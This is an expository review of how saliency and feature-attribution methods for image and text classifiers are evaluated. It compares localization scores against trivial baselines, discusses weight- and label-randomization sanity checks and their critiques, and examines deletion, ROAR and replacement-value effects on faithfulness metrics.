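Choe and colleagues used such a blob to check progress in weakly supervised localization, where researchers train a network on image labels such as "duck", without marking where the duck is, and then use its heatmaps to find the duck. CAM was an early method of this kind, and later papers reported large improvements on it. Choe and colleagues compared CAM and its successors on three types of network and three datasets. For ImageNet, which has box annotations, they averaged the share of successful boxes over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For a set of bird photographs and for OpenImages, a collection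 of everyday scenes, they used pixel average precision.

They also trained a separate network directly on images with marked objects, using the same 5 to 25 images per class that the other methods could use to choose their settings.

| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Network trained on marked objects | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
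| CAM, rescaled | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On average, CAM closes only 28% of the gap between the blob's score and a perfect score. The five later methods tested on all three datasets averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points lower than CAM. Choe and colleagues attribute the earlier reports of progress partly to the choice of threshold. Many papers had fixed it at 0.2 or tuned it using marked images, and a method can score higher just because its maps suit the threshold. CAM's score also depends heavily on its settings. With randomly chosen settings, it scored 45.0 on a box test with the birds, compared with 54.4 for the blob.

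Choe and colleagues also tested methods designed to explain networks. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, which makes the result look cleaner. On OpenImages, its two variants averaged 44.4 and 44.9, both below the blob's 46.7. The 44.4 is uncertain because the scores for the three networks average 45.7, and the paper's text gives 49.6 for the same variant. Two of the three network scores are above the blob's, and the third, 39.6, is far below it. The other variant is a more reliable example of a method scoring below the blob, since the text gives it an even lower score of 43.8. The plain gradient scored 54.8, so averaging over noisy copies made localization worse.

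A stricter baseline than the blob is to swap heatmaps between images, so that each photograph is paired with another photograph's map. The maps are still smooth and still tend to be bright in the middle, and the objects stay where they are. The swap breaks only the link between a map and its own image, much as borrowed descriptions broke the link between the latent and its own description in the previous section.

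### Tests designed to make guessing harder

The difficult subset of the pointing game was an early attempt to make blind guesses fail. It keeps them from benefiting from large objects, but not from central ones. A random pixel would hit the object less than 25% of the time before the tolerance margin is added, but pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on VOC07. The subset also doesn't measure how a method does on ordinary pictures, the kind people usually want explained.

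Image grids solve both problems. The researcher joins four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid, computes the heatmap for one class, and measures what share of the map falls in the right cell. The chance value is 1/4, or 1/9 for a three-by-three grid. Any map that ignores the class averages exactly this score over all the classes in the grid, because its shares in the cells add up to 1 and each cell is the right answer once. Central blobs and edge detectors therefore average 25% on a two-by-two grid, however good they are at finding objects.

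Many heatmaps depend only weakly on the class. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (*There and Back Again*, 2020) found that features in image networks are less class-specific closer to the input, so maps computed there are less useful for identifying which class the network is responding to. Such a map can still succeed at the pointing game on a photograph of a single dog, but it would score close to chance on a grid.

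Grid tests have other limitations. The network never saw collages in training and may process them unusually. A map also gets full marks for highlighting the sky, as long as that sky is in the right cell. And evidence for one class can appear in another class's cell. If one picture shows a boat and another shows a heron in a lake, the water around the heron may have raised the score for "boat".

Synthetic scenes offer more control. Arras and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI benchmark has 10,000 images, each with 3 to 10 simple objects placed at random on a plain grey floor. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the metric measures whether the heatmap highlights the sphere. Because the objects are in random positions, guessing the centre gives little advantage. The question also changes from case to case, so a map that highlights the same thing every time will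 do badly too.

On almost 40,000 questions about single objects, which the network answered with 98.2% accuracy, relevance mass accuracy ranged from 0.85 for LRP to 0.09 for Grad-CAM. The plain gradient scored 0.49. If the objects in a scene are about equally large, a trivial baseline that finds all of them but ignores the question would score 0.33 with three objects and 0.10 with ten. LRP is far above this range and Grad-CAM slightly below it.

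Arras and colleagues also scored the maps against all objects in the scene together. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored highest at 0.97, and LRP scored 0.96. Against the target object alone, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.71. Its maps almost never highlighted the floor, but they highlighted the wrong object more often than LRP's did. A localization test on single-object images would not have shown this difference.

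When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large targets, the gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and Grad-CAM's from 0.09 to 0.29. They see this as a sign that such questions are easier for the network. But a larger target also has a higher chance value, so part of the increase would have occurred with random maps too, especially for a score as low as Grad-CAM's.

One weakness of the benchmark is that the marked regions leave out the objects' shadows, which the network could use to recognize shapes. To check whether this affected the scores, Arras and colleagues looked at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed.

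They also chose the best settings for each method using the same questions they reported results on. With so many questions, chance had little effect on the choice, but the settings may not suit other tasks. Integrated Gradients needs a blank image, and its score dropped from 0.71 to 0.27 when that image was black instead of the average colour. Most users don't have an answer key they could use to choose between the two.

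Results on CLEVR-XAI also conflict with other tests. Guided backpropagation scored well here, although it had failed when other researchers randomized the network's weights, and Grad-CAM, which had passed that test, came last. It is also hard to apply LRP results from one benchmark to another, because the name covers several rules for dividing up the output. When applied in every layer, one of these rules is the same as excitation backprop, while another did very badly on CLEVR-XAI.

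### Regions marked in scans and texts

The same arithmetic works for medical images, but the numbers are often much smaller. Suppose radiologists have marked lung nodules that cover 1% of the average X-ray. A pointing score of 10% sounds poor, but it is ten times the chance value. The centre of the image is a weak baseline here because it usually shows the spine. But technicians position patients in a standard way, and some diseases are more common in certain parts of the lung. A stronger baseline therefore always points to the spot that was most often diseased in the training images. If that baseline hits 8% of the nodules, most of the heatmap's apparent success comes from where nodules usually occur.

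A perfect score may also be out of reach, because radiologists disagree about where a nodule ends. If a second radiologist's outlines have an average IoU of 0.70 with the first's, 0.70 is a more realistic maximum than 1 in the rescaling formula. With a baseline near zero, an IoU of 0.35 would then be about half of the achievable score.

In text, people mark the words that justify a label, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. A common score is F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. If people marked 20% of the words and a random explanation picks the same number of words, precision and recall are both 0.20 on average, and F1 is about 0.20. The best blind guess is again to select everything, which gives a precision of 0.20, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

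Fixed rules can do better than random guessing. A list of words like "dull", "awful" and "waste" will match many of the words people mark in negative reviews, without using the network. People also tend to mark whole phrases, so scattered random words score almost nothing under a metric that compares phrases, and any real method looks good beside them. Random phrases of the same length are a fairer comparison.

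### When the evidence lies outside the object

Localization metrics face a more basic objection that no baseline can remove. A network may rely on the background, as in the earlier example of boats and water, and a map that correctly shows this loses points. Arras and colleagues mention a classifier that reported a herd of sheep after seeing only green hills.

Choe and colleagues show that this can happen even with ideal maps. Suppose 60% of the water patches in a dataset come from pictures labelled "duck", but only 50% of the patches showing feet do, because geese and gulls have webbed feet too. A map that ranks patches by how strongly they indicate a duck must then rank the water above the feet, so no threshold can separate the duck from its background. They prove that a perfect match is possible only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of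 the background.

As a remedy, they suggest adding pictures of water without ducks to the training data. Water then becomes a weaker sign of a duck, so a network trained on the new data is less likely to rely on it. But retraining changes the network, so this isn't an option for someone who wants to understand an existing one.

The objection also limits what we can conclude from a score below the baseline. LRP's 68.1% on VOC07 could mean that the network relied on backgrounds and only LRP detected it. Other methods scored up to 78.7% on the same network, so their maps differ from LRP's in where they place the strongest evidence, and the pointing game can't determine which maps are right. It can only show that LRP's maps are not evidence that this network relies on the objects.

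A method can also earn a high localization score without becoming more faithful. The methods in *Playing the Network Backward* have a setting that controls how sharply the map concentrates on the main pathways through the network. Sharpening the map raised relevance mass accuracy on the vision transformer from 0.461 to 0.723, while the network and its predictions stayed the same. The version with the best localization did worse than LRP on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-rated pixels and measures how far the network's output falls. The paper acknowledges that sharper maps can lose evidence that the network used outside the object.

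The best localizer in the comparison by Choe and colleagues was a network that had learned to find objects from marked examples, so it explains nothing about any classifier. Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 participants to judge whether an image classifier's answers were right, and gave some of them heatmaps. One kind of heatmap came from a similar tool, a program that highlights the most eye-catching object and has no access to the classifier.

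On ImageNet pictures, people judged 72.1% of the answers correctly with these heatmaps, 72.6% and 73.9% with two real attribution methods, and 72.4% with no heatmap. The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people did better on images where the attribution maps localized the object well. The correlation was at most 0.22 for the pointing game, IoU and box scores, and close to zero in most cases.

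## Do explanations change when the model's weights are randomized?

A heatmap can cover the right object even if it has nothing to do with the classifier. One way to check is to change the network and see whether the heatmap changes too. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues at Google Brain proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where "saliency map" means an attribution map of an image. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Researchers still use these tests but disagree about what a pass or a failure means.

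### Replacing the weights

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace some or all of the weights with random numbers, as if training had not begun.
3. Compute the map of the same image again, for the same class.
4. Measure how similar the two maps are.

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so randomizing them removes it. If a method produces nearly identical maps for the trained and randomized networks, it can't help anyone find out what the trained network learned.

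Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in three ways: all at once, one layer at a time while the other layers kept their trained weights, and in a cascade. The cascade starts with the layer nearest the output and adds the next layer down at each step until the whole network is random. It took 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing pictures.

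Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity between maps. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree. They computed it on the signed values and on the absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average value, contrast and pattern of the maps in small windows. The last measure was the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each patch of a map.

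To estimate these measures' chance values, they compared three methods' maps with maps of random pixels. Every average over 50 images was within 0.005 of zero. But zero is a low baseline, because a random network's map often follows the outlines in the photograph and can resemble another map for reasons unrelated to training. A better reference value is the similarity between maps from two networks with different random weights.

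### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled a 7. They trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images for both.

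Their example is a network that reads CT scans. If its heatmaps look the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmaps don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. This test takes longer because it requires training, and the researchers ran it only on the digits and the clothing. It is also harder to interpret, because a network that has memorized wrong labels may still recognize a particular 3 by its strokes, as a properly trained network does. Correct maps of the two networks would then be partly alike.

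### Which methods passed

The results differed most between the plain gradient and a similar method, guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation also computes the gradient, but it sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the picture cleaner. A ReLU is a unit that outputs positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, then adds them up. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

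| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, outlines remain | Depends on the measure |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |

In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually the same picture for the trained network as for one with completely random weights.

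Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results because they multiply gradients by the image and by its difference from a blank image, respectively. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black (value 0) and the rest are white (value 1), and we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers, representing the gradients of two unrelated networks. If we ignore the signs of the products, their rank correlation is 0.98, because every white pixel ranks above every black one in both. The correlation is zero on average if we keep the signs.

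The same thing happened with a photograph of a bird, whose outline was still visible in the maps after several steps of the cascade. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a randomized network for a real explanation.

### The edge detector

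An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image without a neural network or any training, so it is a trivial baseline for attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods, especially guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. When such a map outlines a bird, viewers may conclude that the network recognized the bird, although an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

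A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides a filter of three by three weights over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The filter covers each pixel in nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that cover it in the positions with a positive result. On a plain wall, the result has the same sign in every position, so all pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions give positive results and others don't, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

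### How a useless method can pass

The weight test checks only whether a method responds to the model, so a method can pass it and still give a wrong explanation. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ from an image of four pixels and ignores the fourth. Its gradient map is 3, 2, 1, 0, which ranks the pixels correctly. A useless method could reverse this ranking by subtracting each value from 3, and its map would still change when the weights are randomized.

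| Method | Trained weights | Random weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 0 |
| Upside-down gradient | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Edge detector | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 1 |

The upside-down method gives its highest value to the pixel that has no effect on the network's output, yet it passes the randomization test as easily as the gradient does. The test only compares maps from the same method, so it doesn't detect an error that the method makes consistently.

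A method could also output random noise, using the network's weights as the seed. New weights would produce entirely different noise, so the similarity between the explanations before and after randomization would be about zero, which counts as a perfect score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting attribution results, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since "a method can pass both and still be uninformative".

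The static would also fail a test that Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2019, described in the online catalogue of explanation metrics run by DFKI, a German AI research centre. The test shifts all inputs by a fixed amount and adjusts the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift, so the network's outputs stay the same. The map should stay the same too, but the static changes completely if those constants are part of the seed.

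### Does the result depend on the task?

A failure is also ambiguous. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random network may too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, with one large object in the middle, may cause the same problem.

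In the terms of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps over a range of tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map of image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. Each task is weighted by its probability given the image. If Λ is not zero, the choice of model affects the map.

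They designed three tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the label, and a network learned to give it with about 77% accuracy.

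On all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks differed clearly. For the paired pictures, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both halves. The plain gradient did as well as guided backpropagation on the tasks with added shapes and paired pictures.

These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2018 failure, that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They also fit its good scores on CLEVR-XAI, where each image contains several objects. But Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged them from example pictures, without similarity scores. Their criterion is also easy to meet, because a clear difference on one task is usually enough. They acknowledge that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods. The original warning still applies to ordinary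 photographs of single objects, where a guided backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared Inception, an image classifier, with BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On images, omitting the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. On text, the typical similarity was near zero either way. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's importance is the sum of the attributions to those numbers. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel, so the sum retains little of the input.

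Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomization on text than on images. However, they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation for both, the typical value fell to about zero for images as well as text, so the difference may come more from the measures than from the models. Their advice to compute maps with and without multiplying by the input, and to compare the two, doesn't depend on whether text and images differ.

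### What survives below random layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 regions that a map rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse when the weights were randomized. The blurring test isn't a perfect standard either, because it produces unnatural images. But Binder and colleagues also found reasons to expect good maps to do badly when weights are randomized layer by layer from the top down.

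One reason is that randomizing layers from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map must leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the image network VGG-16 and randomized the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and left the lake and the grass dark.

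Strong signals also usually stay strong after passing through random weights. Suppose two groups of units are the same size, but every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any in the other. A theorem in the paper implies that the weaker group will outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even though the layers above it have random weights.

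Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, which is the correct result because the network itself had barely changed.

These arguments explain why maps should stay partly similar early in a cascade. They don't apply to the last step, when no trained layer is left. In the 2018 experiments, guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even at that step, so Yona and Greenfeld's defence of that method is better.

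### Why noisy maps score well

Binder and colleagues' other objection concerns the similarity measures. For a window in map A and the same window in map B, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average value in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero, and so is the second factor. Binder and colleagues proved that when the covariance can't be negative, no map can be expected to do better than this. The best possible score therefore goes to static.

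Noise can also improve the scores of real maps. Suppose a method's maps of the trained and randomized networks have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, the correlation falls to 0.4. The method now seems twice as sensitive to the weights, although it has only become noisier. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are very noisy, which may explain part of the gradient method's success in 2018.

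Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the model changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). They kept the signs of attribution values wherever signs carry meaning, because Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had shown that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test when signs are kept. They also used several datasets because of evidence that results depend on the task.

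Binder and colleagues had suggested that randomizing from the bottom layer up might work better, and Hedström and colleagues tried it. In both orders, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first step. But the maps changed faster when the bottom layers were randomized first, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started from the top, but it responded more when it started from the bottom. Both orders end with a fully random network, so the order affects only the steps in between.

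To reduce noise, their Smooth test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them. In the example above, this would raise the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.78 if the noise in the maps were independent from copy to copy. In the experiments, SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods and hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

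Their Efficient test avoids comparing maps directly. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e)

where ξ(e) is the entropy of the map from the trained network and ξ(ê) that of the map from a fully random one. The idea is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be more disordered. Static is equally disordered in both cases and scores about zero.

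The Efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every combination of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also included random maps as a control, which scored lower than on the original test but still narrowly beat LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. The entropy also ignores where the values are. If randomizing the weights moved a map's values from the dog to the lawn without changing them, the score would be zero, even though the method had responded to the weights.

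Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of datasets, networks and sets of methods, the Efficient test averaged 0.65, the Smooth test 0.62 and the original test 0.61. The original never scored highest, but the other two improved on it only slightly. All the attribution methods produced at least somewhat different explanations when the weights changed, so they all pass under Binder and colleagues' yes-or-no rule.

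### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. The researchers examined 15 detections by eye and gave a saliency map points for signs that it had changed, such as a different texture, and for not looking like an edge detector's output. The highest possible score was 7.

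All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD, an older detector. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and that EfficientDet is the most interpretable of the three detectors.

Part of the difference arises because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet has none. On this detector, guided backpropagation is therefore identical to the plain gradient, which had passed the original test. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced maps with a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even when the highlighted area had moved.

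Padmanabhan and colleagues also ran the label test on sonar images of underwater rubbish. They trained an SSD detector on random labels and perturbed bounding boxes, and all the methods they tried produced different maps for it than for a detector trained on the correct data.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers use the weight test to support a new method, often simplifying the test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of a vision transformer from the top down and judges the maps by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measures the change in explanations with two correlations, and the rank correlation falls more steeply than the ordinary one when the classification layer is randomized. Transformers have skip connections around every block, so Binder and colleagues'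 warning about partial randomization applies to them too.

Other versions of the test measure slightly different things. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, re-initializes the whole network and counts a significant drop in the average size of the attribution values as a pass, so a map that became fainter everywhere but kept its pattern would also pass. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initializes ten randomly chosen layers in networks of different sizes. Ten layers are a larger share of a smaller network, so the size of the change isn't directly comparable between networks.

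*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16. Maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, hardly change, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites Binder and colleagues' objections and uses the test only as an additional diagnostic. Limiting the test to this role seems reasonable, since all the layers that extract features from the image keep their trained weights.

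*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases in photographs, reports results for a full cascade. The table gives the rank correlation with the original map, averaged over 40 images.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next group of blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

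*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and advises caution about its localization scores. But the high values at the top of the table are hard to interpret, because the lower layers are still trained and SmoothGrad may correctly reflect what they respond to. In the fully random network, the two methods' values differ by only 0.08.

The choice of similarity measure can determine the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces an attribution map as part of its prediction. After full randomization, the map's cosine similarity with the original was still 0.963, which would indicate a clear failure by that measure. However, the top-rated tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and don't vary much. For example, two unrelated maps with values spread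 evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a better reference value, the similarity between maps from different random models. It applies Integrated Gradients to a trained weather model and to five copies with different random weights. If the maps did not depend on the weights, the trained model's maps would be as similar to the random models' maps as those are to one another. They were always less similar. This held for a forecast of Hurricane Laura, and the results were stable across 50 randomly chosen predictions and the 50 with the largest errors.

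Comparing random models with one another accounts for whatever the architecture, the input and the similarity measure contribute. With five random models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. Testing more predictions doesn't lower this minimum, because they all come from the same six models. Adding more random models would lower it, and they need no training.

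## How often do feature attributions beat random ones?

Weight randomization can't show whether a map describes the network correctly, so researchers also use faithfulness metrics, which compare the map with the network's behaviour. Most of these metrics remove parts of the input and measure how much the output changes, since removing an important part should change the output more than removing an irrelevant one.

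Two of these metrics, deletion and insertion, are common for images. In the deletion test, researchers replace an image's pixels step by step, starting with those the map rates highest, and record the network's output for the chosen class after each step. The score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better because the output falls early if the map is good. The insertion test starts with an image that contains only the replacement value and puts the original pixels back in the same order, so a higher score is better.

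For text, the usual metrics are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's output after removing the top-rated words, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only those words. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

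### Why removing anything works

If a model scores a text by adding up a fixed number of points for each word, removing a random fifth of the words removes a fifth of the points on average. The chance value of comprehensiveness is therefore a fifth of the largest possible drop in score. Neural networks' scores often drop far more than that, because the damaged input is unlike their training data.

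In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that recognized 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

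Removing random words can also lower a model's output, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that an attribution map found important words. Suppose removing the map's top-rated words lowers the output by 0.60, and removing the same number of random words lowers it by 0.55. The map's chance-corrected score is then only (0.60 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.11.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy and called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-rated pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A better map should make accuracy fall further. They repeated the training five times for each setting.

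They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts those four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look like a reasonable explanation. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of retrained networks, in percent. Lower is better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

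| Ranking of pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Hooker and colleagues write that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random at every level of pixel removal on all three of their datasets. In their full results, however, guided backpropagation beat random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed. These were the only wins in 45 comparisons, which covered three methods, three datasets and five levels of removal.

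Part of the failure comes from how the pixels were ranked. A pixel with a large negative gradient affects the output strongly, but a ranking from the highest value to the lowest puts it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, so that only their size mattered, the three methods did slightly better than random. This doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better, and Hooker and colleagues left that question open.

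ROAR also has a more basic limitation, because it tests a newly trained network rather than the one the map explains. If a map correctly shows that a network recognizes boats by the water, a new network trained on images without the water can learn to recognize the boats themselves. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

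### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

The random ranking in ROAR removes scattered pixels, whose content can usually be inferred from neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared this with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. On a set of bird photographs with half of the pixels removed, retrained models reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively.

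Both choices ignore the network, but the rectangle scores as an excellent explanation under ROAR. A method whose maps form solid patches should therefore have to beat random patches. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Some of these two methods' lead over scattered random pixels may come from this difference in shape.

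Song and colleagues tested the effect of shape by blurring existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a later test designed to correct some of ROAR's weaknesses. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

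They also give an example in which only the first of two pixels determines the label. A map that always points at the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, whatever the network does. A map can therefore score well on ROAR by finding information in the data that the network doesn't use. Swapping maps between images, as in the localization tests, would give a random baseline with realistic shapes.

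### The replacement value can pick the winner

If the model isn't retrained, the result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a problem even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products.

A linear model has two input pixels with values 10 and 1 and weights 1 and 3, so its output is 10 + 3 = 13. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the output falls by 10 for the first pixel and by 3 for the second. The best map therefore ranks the first pixel higher, as Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do. If removing a pixel instead means darkening it by a random amount that averages 0.5, the output falls on average by 0.5 for the first pixel and by 1.5 for the second. The best map then ranks the second pixel higher, as the plain gradient does.

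Picard and colleagues prove the general version of both results, although their second proof has the wrong sign. In that proof, they add noise between 0 and 1, which brightens pixels on average and makes the gradient's ranking give the worst deletion score. The gradient's ranking gives the best score if the noise darkens pixels. With either kind of noise, the ideal ranking depends only on the weights, whereas it depends on the weights times the pixel values when pixels are replaced with zero.

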